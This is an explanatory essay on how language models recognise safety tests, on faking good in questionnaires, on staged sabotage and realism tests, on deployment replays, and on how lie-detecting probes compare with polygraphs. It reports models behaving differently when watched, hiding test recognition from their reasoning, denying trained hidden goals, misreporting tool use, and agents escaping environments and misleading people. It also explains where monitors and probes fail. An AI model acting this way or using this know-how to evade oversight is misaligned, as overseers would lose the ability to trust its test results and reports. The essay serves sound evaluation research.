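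Training doesn't guarantee that a model will be honest when it thinks no one is checking. Raters can reward only what they see, so a model that is honest only when someone seems to be judging it could earn the same rewards as one that is always honest.

### Flattering answers to questionnaires

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign of the problem. The researchers gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch so that the model couldn't see earlier items. The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, of GPT-4, then one of the strongest models.

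| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait moved in the flattering direction. Conscientiousness changed by about three times the gap of 0.45 between human job applicants and other people.

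Two further results suggest that recognition mattered, although a longer list of questions could also change the answers for other reasons. After seeing only five items, GPT-4 and two other models could identify a personality questionnaire more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 what the questionnaire was, its answers became more flattering even with one item at a time. Rewording every item so that agreement counted against the trait cut the average change from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54, so a habit of agreeing can't explain all of the change.

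None of this shows that GPT-4 was faking good in the sense used for people, who fake good when their answers misrepresent what they believe about themselves. GPT-4 may have imitated how people usually answer such questionnaires, or repeated the agreeable manner that its training rewarded.

Forced choice reduces faking in models, as it does in people. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities. The models answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. They rated 60 statements individually and also compared them in 30 pairs matched for desirability. On the rating scales, scores for all five traits shifted by a statistically significant amount between the honest and faked answers in all nine models, making 45 shifts in total. On the matched pairs,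 only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

The experiment used only 50 invented people and a strict correction for its many comparisons, so it could easily have missed a moderate shift. The pairs also recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately, perhaps partly because they produced half as many answers. The experiment tested how well a model can play a role under each format, not the model's own tendencies.

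### Whether self-descriptions match conduct

Researchers who take these questionnaires seriously can point to regularities in the answers. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. After training, the models' Big Five answers varied 40% less from one run to the next. Their traits also correlated with one another more as they do in people. For example, when a model's answers scored higher for conscientiousness, they also scored higher for self-control.

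Consistent answers could still be wrong, so Han and colleagues compared how 12 trained models described themselves with how they behaved. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking. Another tested whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

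Telling models to adopt a personality had a similarly shallow effect. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as much more agreeable but were hardly any more likely to give in to the user.

Larger models did somewhat better. The share of links in the expected direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, and with 12 models, the chance that at least one would do that well by luck is about one in four.

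The study's figures for each model come from differences between runs of that same model, and training had made those differences small. The figures therefore can't show whether a model that describes itself as more careful than other models really is, which weakens the study's case. Han and colleagues also studied models that don't reason in writing before they answer, so newer models may differ.

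A model that describes itself poorly may still behave consistently. Conscientious people rate themselves as helpful, but other people's ratings barely agree with theirs, and we don't conclude from this that they have no character. A record of what a model does in many situations is better evidence than its self-description, as it is for employees. That record is only useful if the model would act the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

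### Asking a model whether it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best accuracy index in Needham's study was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task. The same index was used earlier for the polygraph, but here it measures how well a model distinguishes tests from real use, with 0.50 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy.

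Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts and found values from 0.76 to 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it gets the chance, unless it suspects a test. Suppose also that it wrongly suspects a test in 10% of real conversations, and that its levels of suspicion follow bell curves.

| Accuracy index | Tests it recognises | How often it misbehaves in tests | How often it misbehaves in real use |
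|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 39% | 61% | 90% |
| 0.89 | 67% | 33% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 15% | 90% |

Even the weakest of these models would look much safer in tests than it is. But the tests would still show that all three are dangerous, because none of the models recognises every test. A model that rarely misbehaves is a greater risk, because recognising just a few tests could be enough to hide the problem completely.

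These indexes probably overstate how often models notice a test without being asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, assuming that the models answer honestly. Asking about tests may also create suspicion. If it does so equally for all transcripts, the index stays the same, because it depends only on which transcripts look more like tests than others. But the question may affect ambiguous transcripts more, which would change the index.

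The results also depend on the choice of transcripts and questions. Every model that Li and colleagues studied rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than conversations with other models. Differences in which model had written the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores. A researcher who compares tests of one model with real conversations from another is therefore partly measuring differences in writing style. Questions that worked well for one model could also work badly for another, so using the same set for every model lowered some indexes by up to 0.08.

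### Reading what a model writes

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the request looks like a test. Developers usually have a second model search the reasoning for such remarks, and publish how often they occur in a system card, the safety report that comes with a new model. This method doesn't prompt the model to consider whether it is being tested, but it misses any recognition that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

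The UK's AI Security Institute used both methods on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures, which come from a system card.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

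Between the two versions, awareness of the test appeared to fall by about four-fifths when measured by remarks in the model's reasoning, but to nearly quadruple when measured by asking the model. A low rate of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test.

Other evidence also suggests that models can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) collected 3,000 answers from each of six models to questions designed to test honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it knew it was being tested, although readings of the models' internal activity distinguished tests from real conversations better than chance. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Mythos model has behaved as if it recognised a test with no sign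 of this in its reasoning.

Readers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning may miss even the remarks it does make. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values affect their answers, compared the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with a summary of it, and found clear signs of awareness in 5.1% of the full versions but only 2.6% of the summaries.

Models also make such remarks when nobody is testing them. Donnelly and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B mentioned that someone might be evaluating it in 14% of answers to one set of harmful test requests and 9.5% of answers to requests from real users. Some of those users may have been trying to test a chatbot themselves. Even so, such a remark is weak evidence of which set a request came from.

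Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was safe, because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator didn't trust the results.

### Where the awareness comes from

Models can learn to look for tests without being taught to. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of answers that mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite research published by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which training aimed purely at improving the abilities of OpenAI's o3 led it to reason about how it would be judged.

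Training a model to please people may make it better at recognising tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more sycophantic became better at detecting signs of a test. A model can therefore become alert to tests without having anything to hide, just as a job applicant may study an interviewer's face because he wants to be liked.

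*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. Describing a fictional company in detail may not reduce that awareness if the model's job there makes no sense.

### Whether recognition changes conduct

A model that recognises a test may behave no differently, or it may behave worse, for example because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Press reports don't always distinguish between recognising a test and changing behaviour in response. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a score of 60% for the model Kimi K2.6 as the share of tests that it both recognised and adjusted to, but a measure of awareness alone can't show that the model adjusted.

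Donnelly and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. But this could be because an obviously harmful request makes a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. To find out whether suspicion causes the refusal, researchers have to change the model's suspicion while keeping the request the same.

Researchers can insert or delete a remark about a test in the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. Donnelly and colleagues report that when Knecht and colleagues did this in 2026, the answers changed only slightly, if at all. The remark may come too late to matter if the model has already settled on an answer, and deleting it may not remove the suspicion behind it.

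Sheshadri and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), also found small effects on conduct. They measured a "compliance gap", roughly how much more often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed. The gap was above one percentage point in only five of 25 models.

But an average can hide effects that go in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined one model, Qwen3-32B, which was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it wrote that the user was testing its ability than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Suppose a model complies with 50% of requests when it suspects nothing, 65% when it suspects a test of ability and 35% when it suspects a test of boundaries. If the two suspicions are equally common, its average compliance when it suspects a test is also 50%, and a study that combines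 them will find no effect. Human applicants similarly exaggerate whatever they think the job calls for.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly, which is called steering. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, identified a pattern of activity in the model QwQ-32B that went with remarks about tests. On a set of harmful requests, the model normally showed awareness of being tested in 22.9% of cases. This fell to zero when the researchers weakened the pattern and rose to 54.7% when they strengthened it. Donnelly and colleagues report that steering also changed how safely models behaved, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

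These changes in behaviour are hard to interpret because the same internal activity may affect both awareness of a test and refusal. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026) identified the 5,000 units in QwQ-32B whose activity changed most when the model wrote about being tested. Holding these units at their usual level almost eliminated such remarks and made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Changing randomly chosen units had little effect on the remarks.

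But refusals also fell in cases where the model hadn't mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues estimated that losing the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. When they repeated the experiment but preserved the part of the units' output that pushes the model towards refusing, about half of the lost refusals returned. In a fall of 20 percentage points, the missing remarks would account for one or two points and the direct effect on refusal for about ten. A researcher who looked only at the total could easily conclude that the model had refused because it recognised the test.

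### How these experiments compare with studies of applicants

Most of these designs have a counterpart in research on job applicants, and they share its weaknesses.

| Study of people | Study of models | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare applicants with other people | Compare test transcripts with real ones | The two groups differ in other ways |
| Tell volunteers to fake | Tell a model to make a good impression | Shows what it can do, not what it does unprompted |
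| Test the same person as an applicant and again with less at stake | Give the same model the same request with and without signs of a test | The suspicion or exaggeration may be present both times |

The last design is the strongest in both fields, and it works better with models than with people because a model starts each new conversation with no memory of the previous one. Researchers can also repeat the comparison as often as their budget allows. New York's police would have needed hundreds of tests to compare old scenarios with new ones, and a developer can run that many automatically. However, hundreds of runs of one request show only how the model handles that request.

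The weakness in the last row is harder to remove. Just as some applicants exaggerate even when little is at stake, a model may treat even the version meant to look real as a test. It then behaves well in both versions, the difference is close to zero, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that being tested doesn't change its behaviour.

Steering is meant to solve this by removing the suspicion itself, which nobody can do to an applicant. But when the same applicant is tested twice, their true disposition is roughly the same both times, so it cancels out of the difference between the two results. If steering also weakens a model's tendency to refuse, the disposition changes along with the suspicion, and the difference no longer measures the effect of suspicion alone.

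## Testing AI systems without their knowledge and reading their internal states

Removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested may change other things about it, so many testers try to avoid arousing suspicion. They stage tasks that look like ordinary use, much as police stage a sting, or have a new model respond to real conversations from past use. Models can still recognise many staged temptations as tests. Replayed conversations look much more like real use, but they reveal only misconduct that is fairly common in real use. Other researchers train classifiers to detect lies from a model's internal activity, much as a polygraph examiner uses bodily reactions. These classifiers work well on some kinds of lie and badly on others, and when lies are rare, nearly all the statements they flag are honest.

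### Giving a model the chance to misbehave

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The researchers told each model that it was an assistant at an AI company and gave it jobs such as generating data to make a model less inclined to protect itself. The assistant could refuse, do the job properly or quietly do it badly. In some versions, it was helping to change itself. Another AI model played the user and made up the output of every tool, so no real research was at risk.

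Choosing bait for an AI model is harder than choosing it for a police officer. It's obvious why $340 might tempt an officer, but nobody knows in advance what would lead a model to misbehave. Souly and colleagues chose some topics because these had provoked unusual behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers checked a subset of those and judged every one a false alarm. Two of the models often refused the work, but they did so openly instead of secretly doing it badly.

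To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers ran ordinary coding tasks in it and compared the transcripts with logs of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, a coding assistant. When they asked models which of two transcripts came from a test, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use, perhaps because companies don't yet give models such sensitive work. The clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the models had thought the scenarios were real.

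In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, so Apollo Research couldn't rule out that it behaves worse outside tests. Within any one scenario, though, GPT-5 wasn't consistently more or less deceptive in the samples that showed awareness than in the others.

### Making the scene more realistic

One way to measure a test's realism is to show a model a staged transcript and a real one and ask which is more realistic. The "realism win rate" is how often it picks the staged one, which should be 50% if it can't tell them apart. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the evaluator real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). This raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests of whether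 models cheat on coding tasks, but it didn't significantly change how often they cheated. Recognising a test may have little effect on this kind of cheating, or the models may still have recognised too many tests for a difference to show.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used a copy of the tested model as a critic, something police planning a sting cannot do with a suspect. Before each turn, the evaluator drafted several moves, the copy identified what looked fake, and the evaluator revised them. The copy then picked the most realistic version.

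| Tested model | Realism win rate, ordinary staged test | Realism win rate, with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revised tests also brought out different misconduct. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests buried in routine work, although it refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary tests. GPT-5.5 behaved better, because the revised tests rarely created the crises in which it had taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Since the critic changed the tests' temptations as well as their realism, these results can't show how much recognising a test affects behaviour.

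*Measuring eval awareness* reports that judges favour whichever transcript comes second. The order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points when Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and by 7 to 9 when Opus 4.5 was. Randomising the order doesn't fully solve this, because a judge that always picked the second transcript would then give every test a win rate of 50%. A biased judge can therefore make a fake-looking test seem realistic.

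Better details may not be enough to make a test convincing. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* found that realistic opening messages improved the first turn but not the whole transcript. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that suspicion caused by the task itself is hard to remove, and describes an attempt to reduce it by preparing the files, instructions and plan before the test starts.

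### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also reuse real situations instead of inventing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
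3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
4. After releasing the model, count the same kinds in real use and compare.

To use this method, a police force would have to send a new officer to every call that a colleague answered last month. The method includes no staged temptation, so it measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work, not what it would do if someone tempted it.

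GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replays and 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It recognised at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. Some of those were undisguised maths problems and coding exercises, but it also recognised nearly all the scenarios designed to reveal scheming.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations and forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. Across three releases, the forecasts correlated with real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 15 cases per 100,000, the real rate might be 10.

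The correlation makes the method look better than it is. A kind of misbehaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next, so assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall for GPT-5.4 as the replays did. The replays were more useful where behaviour did change. They were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

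The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but later found 35.2. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the replay system and the real one.

Replaying is harder when a model acts on files and websites, because the real ones have changed since the original run, and giving an untested model access to them could do harm. OpenAI uses another model to imitate how the files and websites would respond. When this simulator could consult the original run, the old code, records of similar tool calls and read-only network services, a judge mistook its version for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

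The main limitation is that replays can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including an example. If they include none, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, by the same reasoning as for New York's clean test results. At that rate, a model that then had a billion conversations could fail up to 3,000 times.

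### What happened outside the tests

Staged tests can make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, a system that reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents found no scheming or sabotage, although both had appeared in synthetic tests.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from closed environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. Finding no research sabotage in a test wouldn't have ruled these out, because such a test covers only one kind of misconduct. But the incidents don't show that a particular model passed a test and then misbehaved in the same situation, which would be the clearest evidence that it was behaving well only for the test.

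### How a lie-detecting probe works

As a model processes text, it calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, for roughly every word. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is lying. The simplest kind calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where each *h* is an activation and each *w* is a weight. Researchers collect honest and lying answers, record the activations, and have a computer find the weights that best separate the two groups. They then choose a threshold, often one at which the probe flags 1% of ordinary conversations.

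Some probes resemble a polygraph test more closely. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They score the activations under each answer and subtract one score from the other. The comparison question test also relies more on the difference between two reactions than on the strength of either.

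### Finding lies to train on

In this research, a lie is a statement that the model believes is false, so researchers need evidence of what it believes. That evidence may be that the conversation stated the relevant fact, that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie, or that its training required it to learn the fact.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that models instructed to lie failed to do so in 29% to 41% of one dataset, depending on model size. For example, a model correctly named the beaver as the animal that builds a lodge. A probe trained on such examples would learn to classify true statements as lies.

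Large collections can contain errors too. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, which has 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving had another AI model check part of it. The checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the checked examples labelled as lies. If the checker was right, some of those "lies" may have been true.

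### How accurate probes are

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) reported that probes reading a model's internal states detected deception with above 90% accuracy on some models but no better than chance on the smallest. Another 2025 probe reportedly caught 96% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that this second probe's code set the threshold differently from the published description. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

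They also compared models instructed to lie with models trained to keep a secret, such as a belief about the user's gender. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
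| Probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars. But the researchers had kept only the lies visible in that reasoning, which favoured the judge. Polygraph studies have the same flaw when they count only suspects who confessed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with larger probes and about 153,000 training transcripts. In one set of simulated coding jobs, their best probe detected secret side tasks with an accuracy index of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. They also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The index was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, but only 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 for the other three.

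These results suggest that more data and better probes help, but the researchers again kept only lies that a monitor had spotted in the model's reasoning. A much simpler method compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful. On the hidden goals, it did about as well as the probe, with a median index of 0.913 against 0.908.

### New kinds of lie

Probes often fail on lies unlike those in their training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies. They also did poorly when researchers told a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe that has learned to detect statements the user doesn't expect, rather than false ones, could flag a model for telling the truth.

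*The Geometry of Lies* reports that on one part of Liars' Bench, built from hazardous questions, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes that part as testing lies about the model's own knowledge in a harmful context. For example, a model might deny knowing something dangerous. Depending on the model, Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 separate patterns of activity that encoded deception. This may help explain why a probe trained on one kind of lie misses another.

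### Looking for 100 lies in a million transcripts

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of them deceptive, and a probe that flags 95% of the deceptive ones and 1% of the rest.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 106 of the flagged transcripts is deceptive. At five minutes each, reading all 10,094 would take one person 841 hours, or 21 working weeks. The developer can't use the total to tell whether there is any deception, because the probe would flag about 10,000 transcripts even if none were deceptive, and chance could easily move that number by 100.

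The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the flagged transcripts to be deceptive. A stricter threshold can lower the rate, but it also misses more lies. If scores follow bell curves, a probe with an accuracy index of 0.987 catches about 79 of the 100 lies at a false positive rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.01%, it catches only 28 and still flags 100 honest transcripts.

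A second check helps more here than it does with a polygraph. If a second monitor had the same error rates but its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both would flag about 90 deceptive transcripts and 100 honest ones. In practice, both may make mistakes on the same odd conversations. A false alarm also does less harm than it does in screening for spies, because nobody loses a career, though someone may have to read a user's private conversation.

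### What carries over from tests of people

Three problems with testing people also arise with models. Officers in New York could learn to recognise a routine scenario, and models can likewise recognise a temptation that would not occur in real work. Serious misconduct is rare, so a clean record proves little and most alarms are false. Lie scales penalise genuinely virtuous people, and a probe may similarly flag a model for telling the truth when the user expects a lie.

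AI models' confessions aren't reliable either. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have hidden habits it had never been trained to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of answers.

An evaluator can also rewind a conversation with an AI and try a different approach, which is impossible with a person. The reported rate of misbehavior can then mislead readers, because it depends on how the attempts are counted. If the model misbehaves only in the second of four attempts, the evaluator could report a rate of 0% (the last attempt), 25% (the average) or 100% (any attempt). Souly and colleagues measure all three.

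Published test scenarios can also end up in the text that developers use to train the next model, which has then in effect been coached for the test, as some applicants are. Keeping tests private may slow this down, but it doesn't make them look real. GPT-5.2 recognised about 99% of the tasks in two of OpenAI's private tests as tests.

A developer can retrain a model that fails a test, an option a police force doesn't have with a thief. But the retrained model may behave well only in situations like the test, so the developer needs to check it in scenarios that weren't used in training. It is also not easy to switch off a tendency that a probe has found. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it.

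### Objections to the comparison

Some researchers doubt that these models lie at all. A model trained to call the sky green might still believe it is blue, might now believe it is green, or might produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained for such experiments and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. If a model doesn't hold the belief, a probe that finds no lie may be right. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this explains their worst result, which came from a model trained to do badly at maths. When they showed it an example of its own hidden behaviour, the index rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

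The polygraph's record may also be a poor guide to what probes can achieve, because a probe measures part of the calculation that produces the answer, while a polygraph measures only the body's reactions. Probe results were still improving when Hollinsworth and colleagues ran out of training data, whereas critics of the polygraph see little progress in polygraph research.

A model may also adopt different characters under different instructions, which makes it unclear who is being tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 2%. When the model gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers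 suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may "believe" that it has no such goal. An employer can assume that the applicant they interview is the person who will turn up for work, but a developer can't assume that a test result under one set of instructions holds under another.
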